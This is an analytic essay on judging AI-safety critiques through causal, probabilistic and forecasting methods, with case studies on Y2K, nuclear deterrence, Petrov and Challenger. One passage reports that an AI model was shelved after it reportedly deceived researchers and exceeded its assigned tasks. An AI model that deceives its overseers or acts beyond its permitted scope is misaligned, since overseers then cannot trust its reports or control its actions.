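Under all of these accounts, the missed error is not a cause in the early theft. They disagree about the critic only in the double attack, and part of that disagreement depends on how much detail we include. Halpern shows this with a forest fire for which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough. If we add variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a full cause even under the 2015 definition. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone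 who includes those variables must care how the fire started. Similarly, the missed error is only part of the cause if we ask why there was a blackout at all, but it is a cause if we ask why two gangs were in the system that night.

Leaving out detail can mislead us more seriously. With only E, T and B, the early theft and the double attack have the same equation, so nobody could tell that the thieves attacked first. The company's defender would like to say that they did, because that clears the plan of blame. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that we should treat a possible cause as pre-empted only if independent evidence supports doing so. The defender would need something like login records showing which attack shut down the grid.

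Philosophers have not settled on one definition of causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some of them now favour using several, and *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises the habit of rejecting a definition because it gives an unwelcome result in one of a few standard examples. A person judging a critic can often avoid this dispute, because Halpern proves that a single but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and Beckers shows the same for NESS. The choice of definition starts to matter when something else would have caused the failure even without the flaw.

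### When we know only the chances

So far we have assumed that we know exactly what would have happened without the missed error. Usually we could at best estimate how likely a failure was. For this situation, *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that, when the flaw was present and the failure occurred, the failure would not have occurred without the flaw.

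Suppose that a plan like the company's has a 60% chance of failing with the flaw and a 40% chance without it, and that there is no confounding, so the flaw accounts for the whole difference. The company's plan had the flaw and failed. How likely is it that the flaw was necessary for the failure?

The two percentages do not settle the question. Imagine 100 such plans and sort them by what would happen to each one with the flaw and without it. Here are two ways to do so:

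| What would happen to the plan | Number of plans, first possibility | Number of plans, second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with the flaw or without it | 40 | 0 |
| Fails only with the flaw | 20 | 60 |
| Fails only without the flaw | 0 | 40 |
| Succeeds with the flaw or without it | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 plans fail if they all have the flaw and 40 fail if none do. But the flaw is necessary for only 20 of the 60 failures in the left-hand column, and for all 60 in the right-hand column. Even with a perfect experiment, nobody could tell the columns apart, because the same plan can't be tried both with and without the flaw.

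These are the extremes. If p is the chance of failure with the flaw and q the chance without it, Tian and Pearl prove that, when there is no confounding,

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the lower bound is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3 and the upper bound is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. Tian and Pearl also show that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

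If we assume the flaw never prevents a failure, the probability of necessity is exactly one third. The 40 plans that fail without the flaw would also fail with it, so only 20 of the 60 that fail with the flaw fail because of it. To defend a higher figure, a critic would have to argue that the flaw they object to sometimes prevents failure.

However, managers who know their checks are weak might be more cautious about what they release, and so avoid a failure they would have risked if better checks had made them more confident. If that happens with 10 plans in 100, the flaw is necessary for 30 of the 60 failures, which raises the share to one half.

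Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to a hazard more than doubles the risk of harm. Doubling the risk guarantees that the probability of necessity is at least one half. In the critic's case, the flaw raises the risk of failure only from 40% to 60%, so the critic would fail the courts' test, even though the flaw might have been necessary for every failure. A probability of necessity of at least one half would be guaranteed only if the risk without the flaw were 30% or less.

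*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes that can be ranked, such as no harm, minor harm and catastrophe. A critic could then claim that the company would have had some trouble anyway, but that the flaw turned it into a catastrophe.

### What confounding does to the bounds

Now suppose the percentages come from watching 100 companies that chose their own plans. Fifty have the flaw, and 30 of them fail. Of the other 50, 20 fail, so the rates are still 60% and 40%. But if the companies with the flaw also faced fiercer competition, the bounds of one third and one no longer hold. The probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1 based on these figures alone, even if we assume that the flaw never prevents failure.

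A randomised trial would help, if someone could run one. Suppose it showed that 50 of the 100 companies would fail if none had the flaw. Companies that never had it account for 20 of those failures, so the other 30 would be among the companies that did have it, and 30 of those companies did fail. If the flaw never prevents failure, these are the same 30 companies, and the flaw was not necessary for any of their failures. Suppose instead the trial showed only 30 failures in all. Then only 10 of the companies with the flaw would have failed without it, so under the same assumption it was necessary for 20 of their 30 actual failures, or two thirds. Without that assumption, the share of the 30 failures for which the flaw was necessary ranges from 0 to two thirds in the first case and from two thirds to 1 in the second.

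Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how far confounding can mislead us. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people assigned to take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned not to. Someone using only the trial might calculate that the drug was necessary for 2 of the 16 deaths, or 12.5%. But among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users do. At the trial's death rate, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug, and the non-users already account for all 28. Both users who died would therefore have lived without it, so the probability of necessity is 100%.

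Without such a trial for AI strategies, the critic's 60% and 40% would be somebody's estimates.

The probability of necessity has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the double attack, it is zero for both the missed error and the theft, because removing either one alone would not have kept the lights on. Tian and Pearl accept that it is too crude for cases with several stages, where we also need to know how the cause led to the outcome. A low probability may mean that the flaw did nothing, or that something else was also enough to cause the failure.

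### Three verdicts on a correct forecast

When a critic predicted a disaster and one happened, we can reach one of three verdicts. In the simple story, with one gang and no thieves, the critic was right about both the disaster and its cause. In the early theft case, the critic was right that a disaster would happen, but something else caused it. In other cases, the flaw the critic named was one of several causes.

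A disaster can have more than one but-for cause. Suppose there was no theft, but the gang needed both the released model and a password that a grid employee had leaked. The blackout would not have happened if either had been missing, so each is a but-for cause. The critic was right that the missed error caused the disaster, and would be wrong only to claim that nothing else did. Halpern gives the example of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. Many people would blame the drinking, while a road engineer might blame a sharp bend, and both can be right.

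In the double attack, by contrast, each cause was enough without the other. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure, the degree of responsibility, that separates these cases. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the suspected cause. With the leaked password, nothing else has to change, so the missed error and the leak each have a degree of 1. In the double attack, we first have to remove the theft, so the missed error has a degree of 1/2. If a third gang had also been attacking with a model from another company, the missed error's degree would be 1/3.

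These numbers are not shares of the blame, since two causes can each have a degree of 1, and Halpern admits that the measure is naive. But the difference between 1 and 1/2 matters for preventing the next blackout. Where the gang needed both the model and the password, fixing either problem would have prevented the blackout. After the double attack, the company has to improve both its checking and its security.

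### Does a critic deserve credit whatever the route?

A critic who warned of a disaster might call it pedantic to ask whether the named flaw caused it, since the company ignored the warning and the disaster happened. For some people who heard the warning, the cause doesn't matter. A hospital that bought generators in response would have needed them whichever gang cut off the power.

The critic could add that nobody outside the company knew its security was weak. Some support comes from Halpern's account, in which blame depends on what a person knew at the time. In one of Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, even though nine of them did not cause the death. We can likewise judge that the critic reasoned well from the available evidence. But good reasoning would not make the missed error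 the cause of the blackout, just as sharing the blame does not mean the other nine marksmen killed the prisoner.

If no one can tell from the records which attack shut down the grid, it may be reasonable to give the critic partial credit for the diagnosis. According to Puppe and Wright (2016), when causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove, some courts similarly presume it or make defendants pay in proportion to its probability. They do not usually impose liability when causation is clearly absent, and a critic has no better claim to credit for the diagnosis if the named flaw clearly played no part.

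The main reply to the objection is that people look for causes to decide what to fix. Balke and Pearl describe "plan repair" as working out what went wrong and how to put it right. In their example, a firing squad shoots a prisoner dead on a captain's order. Stopping one rifleman would not have saved the prisoner, because the others would still have fired. Similarly, if the company had acted on the critic's diagnosis and hired more checkers, the thieves would still have blacked out the grid in March.

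This reply is weaker than it looks, because better security alone would not have prevented a blackout either. The thieves would have failed in March, but the gang with the released model would have succeeded in April. The company needed both repairs, and the critic had identified one of them, even though the missed error did not cause the blackout. If no gang had been waiting for the release, better security would have been enough and the critic's repair would have been useless. The theft is the cause in both cases, so to judge the critic's repair we also need to know what would have happened if the theft had failed.

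The critic's advice may also have been broader than the diagnosis. Handing over less research would not have stopped the thieves. But suppose the critic had urged the company not to train the model at all. That advice would have prevented the blackout, because there would have been no weights to steal or release, but the critic never gave that reason. We could credit the critic with recommending a better alternative. However, not training the model would have prevented any disaster involving it, so the blackout would be poor evidence that the critic understood what was wrong with the plan.

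## If the plan succeeds or is changed, was the critic wrong?

The blackout stories all ended in the kind of disaster the critic had predicted. Suppose instead that the AI company hands over its safety research, and after two years no serious error has reached a released model. By our earlier calculation, this should lower our confidence in the critic from 50% to 33%. But we based that calculation only on the end result, and we assumed that the company carried out the plan the critic had read.

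A plan can succeed in four ways even though a critique of it was sound. The flaw may never show because the AI systems happen to make no serious error in research that a release depends on. An error may get past the checkers, but an engineer finds it by luck before the release. Managers may quietly repair the flaw, for instance by moving twenty more people into checking. Or managers may change the plan because they read the critique, for instance by cutting the handover in half.

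| What happened | What the public sees | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Events never exposed the flaw | A safe release | No serious errors, so no test of whether the checkers would catch one |
| The company was lucky | A safe release | An error that passed every planned check and came to light by accident |
| Managers repaired the flaw quietly | A safe release | More checkers than in the written plan, or less research handed over |
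| The warning changed the plan | A safe release, perhaps after an announced change | Discussions of the critique, followed by the change |
| The critic was wrong | A safe release | Serious errors that the checkers caught under the original plan |

Even people inside the company may struggle to tell whether the critique caused a change to the plan. Staff may have noticed the problem before the critique arrived, and managers may not want to admit that an outsider persuaded them. Either way, the plan that succeeded was different from the one the critic attacked, so its success is little evidence that the original would have worked. Who prompted the change affects only how much credit the critic gets for it.

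### Luck and the long nuclear peace

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by threatening a devastating reply. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and people have argued for decades about whether that is due to luck. Supporters of deterrence say the strategy works. Critics say we have been lucky so far, and that an accident or a misjudgement could start a war that nobody wants.

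If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

The long peace is therefore strong evidence against a critic who put the risk of nuclear war at 5% a year, but weak evidence against one who said 1%, because so long a peace is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. But a 1% annual risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next 77 years.

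These figures also don't show whether deterrence kept the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argues that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided a major war anyway, because they remembered the Second World War, feared the destruction another would bring and were broadly satisfied with their positions. If Mueller is right, a safer plan without nuclear weapons might have kept the peace just as well.

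Near misses provide more evidence than the number of peaceful years. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. A supporter of deterrence can say that the safeguard worked because a person assessed the warning and made the right decision, while a critic can say that a different officer might have reported the warning as a real attack.

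Each of them may be right to feel vindicated, depending on what they disagreed about beforehand. The yearly risk of war from false alarms is roughly the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to war. Suppose the supporter puts this risk at 0.1% and the critic at 1%. They could have arrived at those numbers in different ways:

| What they disagree about | Supporter's view | Critic's view | What a false alarm that ends safely shows |
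|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard | One alarm a decade, and 1 in 100 leads to war | One alarm a decade, and 1 in 10 leads to war | Favours the supporter by 1.1 to 1 |
| The number of alarms | One alarm a century, and 1 in 10 leads to war | One alarm a decade, and 1 in 10 leads to war | Favours the critic by 10 to 1 |

Suppose the supporter and the critic disagree about the safeguard, and the supporter gave a safe ending a 99% chance while the critic gave it 90%. Both expected a safe ending, so the near miss is little evidence for either side. If they instead disagree about how often alarms happen, and the critic expected ten times as many, the alarm is evidence for the critic and the safe ending does not offset it. Two people arguing about Petrov will probably misunderstand each other unless they say which number they dispute.

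### How people judge a near miss

People seem drawn to the reassuring interpretation. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

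A second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data about failures and gave one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. This group was more willing to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and conclude that these participants felt less danger but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

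So observers will probably give the company too much credit if an engineer finds an error by accident. They will remember the safe release and think the critic exaggerated. But the experimenters wrote the story, so they knew that chance had saved the manager. In Petrov's case, people dispute whether chance or a good safeguard prevented a war.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) explains how a prediction can change what it predicts. He describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. In a footnote, he calls the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because people change their behaviour in response to it. Neither can happen in astronomy, since predicting when Halley's comet will return does not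 affect its orbit.

A critique of the AI company could prevent the failure it predicts or help cause it. Managers might respond by hiring more checkers, so that the failure never happens. But the critique could also frighten investors, and the company might then lay off checkers to save money and let an error through. The critic would then seem to have been right. Merton warns that a prophet in this position will cite events "as proof that he was right from the very beginning".

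Economists asked whether a public forecast could be accurate under these conditions. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would always disturb the economy they described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate forecast is possible if people's response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

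To see how this works, let f be the chance of failure that the critic publishes, and let R(f) be the actual chance after the company reacts. The forecast is accurate if R(f) = f. Suppose the company hires more checkers the more alarming the forecast is, so that

R(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f.

| Critic's published forecast of failure | Actual chance of failure after the company reacts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
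| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 15% |

Suppose the original plan has a 60% chance of failing. A critic who publishes that figure describes the original plan correctly, but the company reacts and the risk falls to 30%. In this example, only a forecast of 40% would still be accurate after publication. At least one such forecast must exist if the actual risk varies continuously with the published forecast. The actual risk can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

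The accurate forecast is worse for the company, however, because it leaves a 40% chance of failure, while the inaccurate forecast of 60% leaves only 30%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where a doctor may predict an illness to prevent it. A critic who cares about safety may want the forecast to turn out wrong and may be tempted to exaggerate, but that would work only until the company learned to discount the warnings.

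### When no single forecast can be right

If a company switches plans when a forecast crosses a threshold, the critic may have no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose a full handover has a 60% chance of failure and a smaller one has a 10% chance. The critic forecasts the chance that the company's handover will fail, and the company chooses the smaller one if the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true chance 10%, and any other forecast makes it 60%.

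*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses this "prophet's dilemma" using the example of a forecast of Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing. Its solution is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each possible response. The critic would say, "60% if you hand over everything, and 10% if you hand over only what you can check." Both numbers can be correct whichever plan the company then chooses.

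This works only if the warning affects the result solely through the company's choice. If the critique also scares staff into checking more carefully during a full handover, the 60% will be too high. The critic could add another condition, such as how many hours staff spend on each paper, but can't list every possible reaction.

Boeken and colleagues also separate the observable part of a conditional forecast from the counterfactual part. If the company chooses the smaller handover, the result provides some evidence about the 10% but none about the 60%, even though the company changed its mind because of the 60%.

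### What machine learning adds

Machine learning researchers took up the problem because their models often influence the people whose behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper represents this effect with a "distribution map", which assigns to each possible model the data that would result from using it.

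They then distinguish two kinds of good model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the smallest average error once we count how each model would change the data. The two can differ, as the critic's forecast shows. If we measure error by its average square, the stable forecast is 40%, because the resulting failure rate is also 40%. But the error for any forecast f works out at

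0.6 − 1.7f + 2f²,

which is smallest when f is 42.5%. That forecast is slightly too high, since it lowers the actual risk to 38.75%. It still scores better because an outcome with a 38.75% chance is a little easier to predict than one with a 40% chance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A forecaster can reduce errors by understanding the world better or by pushing it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

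A forecaster can have a good record and still lack insight. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions, even if the predictions change the events. Calibrated means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The result holds even when a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump, because the forecaster can choose between predictions at random. But these predictions may explain none of the variation in what happens.

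Suppose a critic advises 100 companies, each of which will switch plans if told that its chance of failure is above 50%. The critic tells 80 of them, chosen at random, that the chance is 50%, and tells the other 20 that it is 50.1%. The 80 go ahead with the full handover and 48 fail, while the 20 switch and 2 fail. Overall, 50 of the 100 companies fail, almost exactly as forecast. Yet nobody could learn from these forecasts that the full handover is six times as likely to fail as the other plan.

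### Did the Year 2000 warnings prevent a disaster?

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers warned that in 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900, and that banks, power stations and government offices could stop working. Organisations spent years finding and rewriting the affected code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government.

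Hundreds of faults came to light after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments arrived late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well than usual. Either the repairs had prevented a disaster or there had been little danger.

People who doubted the danger could point to Italy, Spain and Russia. Most analysts agreed that these countries had spent less per person than the United States, and they also avoided serious disruption. If they managed with so little, much of the American money seems to have been wasted.

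The Senate committee had several replies. The United States relied more on computers and had more closely connected systems, so it had more to repair. Countries that started late could use diagnostic software and lessons from the United States. Multinational companies fixed their own systems abroad and pushed their host countries to prepare. Other organisations turned back their computers' clocks, which postponed the problem, or switched to manual operation and kept extra staff ready.

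Several of these replies describe interference, the problem of comparing countries that affect one another. If American spending also protected Italy, the difference between the two countries would understate what the spending achieved. But this justifies only part of the $100 billion. Somebody had to develop the tools first, but everybody else in the United States did not necessarily have to spend as much as they did. The late starters' experience is some evidence that a later, cheaper repair would have been enough for organisations able to copy others.

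The count of failures is also unreliable. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that 32 countries, including Australia, Germany and Britain, had reported no incidents to the official international centre, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, explained that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. People could keep quiet about a faulty billing system, but a national power cut would be very hard to hide.

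One part of the warning was badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as medical devices, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Engineers had these results before the date arrived, so luck on the day cannot explain the gap.

The senators judged that the spending had been necessary, but they were partly judging their own work, since they had held 35 hearings to encourage it. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports independent support from Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject. He argued that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But the boards had heard the same warnings as the government, and they had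 reason to fear lawsuits if anything failed. Congress had even passed a law in 1999 to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits.

Engineers could get better evidence about any single program by running an unrepaired copy with its clock set forward to 2000. Such a test could show that a payroll program would have failed, but not whether thousands of such failures would together have caused a recession or whether staff would have fixed them within a week.

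The people who gave the warnings were right that the software had a real flaw but wrong about how many chips would fail. Whether the full $100 billion was necessary remains uncertain.

### A release that nobody will observe

OpenAI recently cancelled a release for safety reasons. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model reportedly tried to deceive the researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

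Suppose two people had criticised OpenAI's plans beforehand. The first said that the new model would deceive its users and do serious harm. The test results support the claim about deception, but because OpenAI cancelled the release, nobody will find out whether it would have caused serious harm. The second said that OpenAI would never let its own safety tests stop a major release, and the cancellation counts directly against that claim.

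### What the critic must say beforehand

A defender of the AI company's plan could reasonably complain that these explanations make the critic impossible to refute. If the plan fails, the critic claims to have been right, and if it succeeds, the critic says the company was lucky or its managers must have listened.

The complaint is justified when the critic brings up the explanation only after the result. Recall that the critic forecast a 60% chance of failure and the defender 20%. Suppose the critic had added at the start, "There is an even chance that the company will cut back, and then the risk is only 10%." The critic's overall forecast would have been 35%. This makes a success less damaging, but it also makes a failure less impressive:

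| When the critic mentions that the company may cut back | Confidence in the critic after a failure | Confidence in the critic after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 33% |
| Before the plan begins | 64% | 45% |
| Only if the plan succeeds | 75% | 45% |

In the last row, the critic takes the better number from each of the others. We can check that this is cheating. With even starting odds, the plain forecasts of 60% and 20% give failure an average chance of 40%. Our expected confidence in the critic would then be

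0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 45% = 57%.

But we started at 50%, and before seeing any evidence, nobody should expect it to make them more confident in the critic. The first two rows both average 50%, apart from rounding.

Each of these explanations therefore requires the critic to have made a different commitment beforehand. A critic can say that events never exposed the flaw only if they said in advance what would expose it and roughly how often that would happen. If the critic expected a serious error every three months and two years of careful audits find none, the critique was wrong about how often the flaw would be exposed, even if the checkers were as weak as the critic said.

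A critic can attribute the plan's success to luck only if they described beforehand what a near miss would look like and which safeguards would not count as luck. For example, an error that an engineer finds by accident would count as a near miss, but one that the company's planned final review catches would not, because the review exists to catch errors.

A critic can claim that a repair saved the plan only if they said beforehand what repair would be enough. Otherwise almost any new hire or change of procedure could be the excuse. To claim that the warning worked, the critic must have forecast separate results for the original plan and the changed one. There should also be some evidence that the warning influenced the decision, such as meeting minutes. Public critics can meet these conditions without access to the company's files, though they may need an auditor to find out later what happened.

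The Year 2000 warnings varied widely by this standard. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Bennett in June 1998 as unsure whether the problem would be "a bump in the road" or would trigger a worldwide recession. That was honest, but almost nothing that happened in 2000 could have contradicted it. By March 1999, Bennett's committee said that organisations had to do more "to avert serious disruptions", as Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* reports. This was at least a conditional warning, although it didn't specify how much more would be enough. The committee also named gaps that people could later check. For example, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* pointed out that the country had no national strategic plan to keep critical infrastructure running.

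With commitments like these, a success can show that a critic was wrong. Suppose the AI company's critic said that the checkers would miss at least one serious error in ten. The company keeps its original plan and staffing, plants 40 serious errors in the research without telling the checkers, and they catch every one. If the critic were right, the chance of catching all 40 would be at most 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The critic could still object that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. But the critic would then have to describe what a harder error looks like, and the company could plant some of those.

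## What can evidence from inside one history establish?

Once a plan has ended in disaster, investigators can no longer plant errors to see whether the checkers catch them, but they can still examine what remains, such as messages, approval times and saved copies of the model. Political scientists call this process tracing, the systematic search of a single case for evidence about what caused the outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls this evidence "diagnostic". Like a medical symptom, it helps to tell one explanation from another.

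The critic blames the blackout on overwhelmed checkers who missed an error in the safety research. To test this, an investigator lists this explanation and its rivals, works out what evidence each would have left if it were true, and only then looks for it.

| Explanation | What it would probably leave behind |
|---|---|
| Overwhelmed checkers missed the error | A hasty approval of the faulty paper and no written objection |
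| Checkers caught the error but managers overruled them | A written objection, followed by a decision to release anyway |
| Engineers altered the model after the safety tests | An earlier version that still refuses to help with attacks |
| The gang used a stolen copy | Signs that someone copied the weights, and no trace of the gang among the released model's users |

### Four tests and what they are worth

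Some finds are worth much more than others. Collier describes four tests, adapted from the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett:

- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. For example, a checker might have complained about the workload a few months before the release.
- A hoop test is one that an explanation has to pass to stay in the running, although passing proves little. If the checkers were overwhelmed, there should have been a long queue of papers on the day they approved the faulty one. But there may have been a long queue on most days.
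- A smoking gun strongly confirms an explanation if it turns up, but its absence means little. A checker might have written to a friend that day, "I approved it without reading it." Few people put such things in writing.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose the company records the screen during nearly every approval, and the recording shows the checker approving the faulty paper without opening it.

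We can put numbers on these tests with the likelihood ratios we used earlier for forecasts. Suppose investigators would find the checker's message 30% of the time if the flaw caused the blackout, and 2% of the time otherwise. Finding it multiplies the odds that the flaw was the cause by 30 ÷ 2 = 15. Not finding it multiplies them by 70 ÷ 98, or about 0.71. If we start at even odds, finding the message raises our confidence that the flaw was the cause to 94%, and not finding it lowers our confidence only to 42%.

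A long queue would be weak evidence that the flaw was the cause, but the absence of one would be strong evidence against it. Suppose investigators would find a long queue 95% of the time if the flaw was the cause and 50% of the time otherwise. Finding one multiplies the odds that the flaw was the cause by only 95 ÷ 50 = 1.9. Not finding one multiplies them by 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1, which cuts our confidence from 50% to 9%.

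| Test | Chance of the trace if the flaw was the cause | Chance otherwise | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. Mahoney points out that when investigators are unsure how to read the evidence, hoop tests and smoking guns weaken into straws in the wind. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four names because evidence differs in degree and not in type. They also warn that the numbers are partly arbitrary. If the critic thinks the message had a 2% chance of turning up if the flaw was not the cause, and the company's defender thinks 10%, finding it multiplies the odds that the flaw was the cause by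 15 for the critic and by 3 for the defender, but they at least know which estimate to argue about.

Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each new clue in the light of those already counted. If investigators find both the message and the queue, multiplying 15 by 1.9 to get 28.5 would count some of the evidence twice, because a checker who skips a paper probably has a long queue whatever caused the blackout. Suppose that, having read the message, we would expect a long queue 99% of the time if the flaw was the cause and 90% of the time if it was not. The queue then adds a factor of only 1.1, and the total is 16.5.

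### Working through a list of suspects

In 1974 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a related approach called the modus operandi method, after the detective's term for a criminal's characteristic way of working. *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology* (Scriven, 2008) gives a later version. The investigator lists the possible causes of this kind of event and the "footprints" each one leaves, then keeps only the causes whose footprints are all present. If more than one remains, they are joint causes.

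Scriven used the method to study aid to extremely poor farmers in East Africa. After finding that the farmers' welfare had improved, the evaluators checked for more than a dozen other possible causes, such as government programmes, money sent home by relatives and higher milk prices.

Scriven's method doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise, so it still works when there is a backup cause. In the early theft, thieves blacked out the grid before the company could release its flawed model. No complete trail leads from the missed error to the blackout, so the method rules out the error as a cause. Mohr (1999) suggests that people find the method persuasive because they already use a physical idea of causation alongside the counterfactual one.

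Requiring every trace a cause might leave is too strict when causes do not reliably leave them. An investigator who insisted on finding the checker's message would clear the checkers in 70% of the cases where they were to blame.

The method also depends on a complete list of possible explanations. Collier's example of elimination working well is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which somebody drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and a horse trainer dies of a crushed skull. Holmes rules out one suspect because only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged the curry. The trainer could not have crushed his own skull, which leaves the racehorse. Several straws in the wind also point to the racehorse, including an odd surgical knife that suggests the trainer meant to injure the horse.

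Real investigators have no author to limit the suspects, so their list may leave out the true explanation. Suppose our investigator gives each of the four explanations in the first table a 20% chance and gives the other 20% to something nobody has thought of. Ruling out three of the four raises the fourth to only 50%, unless the evidence also counts against the unknown explanation. Scriven accepts that the list may be incomplete for new kinds of event and advises extending it when necessary. Disasters caused by advanced AI would be a new kind of event.

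### How investigators traced the loss of Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Each of its two booster rockets was built in segments, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's engineers had judged the joint design unacceptable, but that the agency had not accepted their judgement. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had likewise not accepted that early tests showed a serious flaw.

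The Commission considered many other explanations, including sabotage, the main engines, the satellite on board and the external fuel tank. It ruled many of them out with what amount to hoop tests. If hydrogen had been leaking from the tank at lift-off, the rockets would have ignited it, and cameras would have filmed dense black smoke and open flame for as long as the leak burned. The footage showed no such fire.

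A crack in the booster's solid fuel looked like a more promising explanation, because it might account for the pressure in the right booster, which was 22 pounds per square inch higher than in the left one shortly after lift-off. But a crack of that kind would have kept the pressure high for about 60 seconds, and it stayed high for no more than 24.

The evidence pointing to the joint was much more specific. Film showed puffs of smoke less than a second after ignition, coming from the lowest joint between segments of the right booster, between 270 and 315 degrees around its circumference. At about 58 seconds, a flame appeared at roughly 307 degrees. Salvage teams later recovered pieces from both sides of that joint, with a large hole burned through at the same place.

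This match would be unlikely by chance. The two boosters had six such joints between them, and the smoke came from a section covering an eighth of one joint. If the later burn were unrelated to the smoke and equally likely to start anywhere on any joint, it would start in that section about one time in 48. The real chance is somewhat higher, because a nearby strut pulled this part of the joint further open and it was also the coldest part, so any leak was more likely to start there. Even so, the match is hard to explain unless the smoke was the beginning of the leak.

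Laboratory tests showed how the leak could have started. When a rocket ignites, the gap at the joint widens within a fraction of a second, and the squeezed O-ring has to spring back to fill it. The Commission found that a ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times as responsive as one at 30°F (−1°C). Engineers also tested rings in small rigs with a gap as narrow as the failed joint's probably was before ignition. The rings did not seal at 25°F, slightly colder than the failed joint, which was at about 28°F. They did not seal consistently without letting gas past until the temperature reached 55°F.

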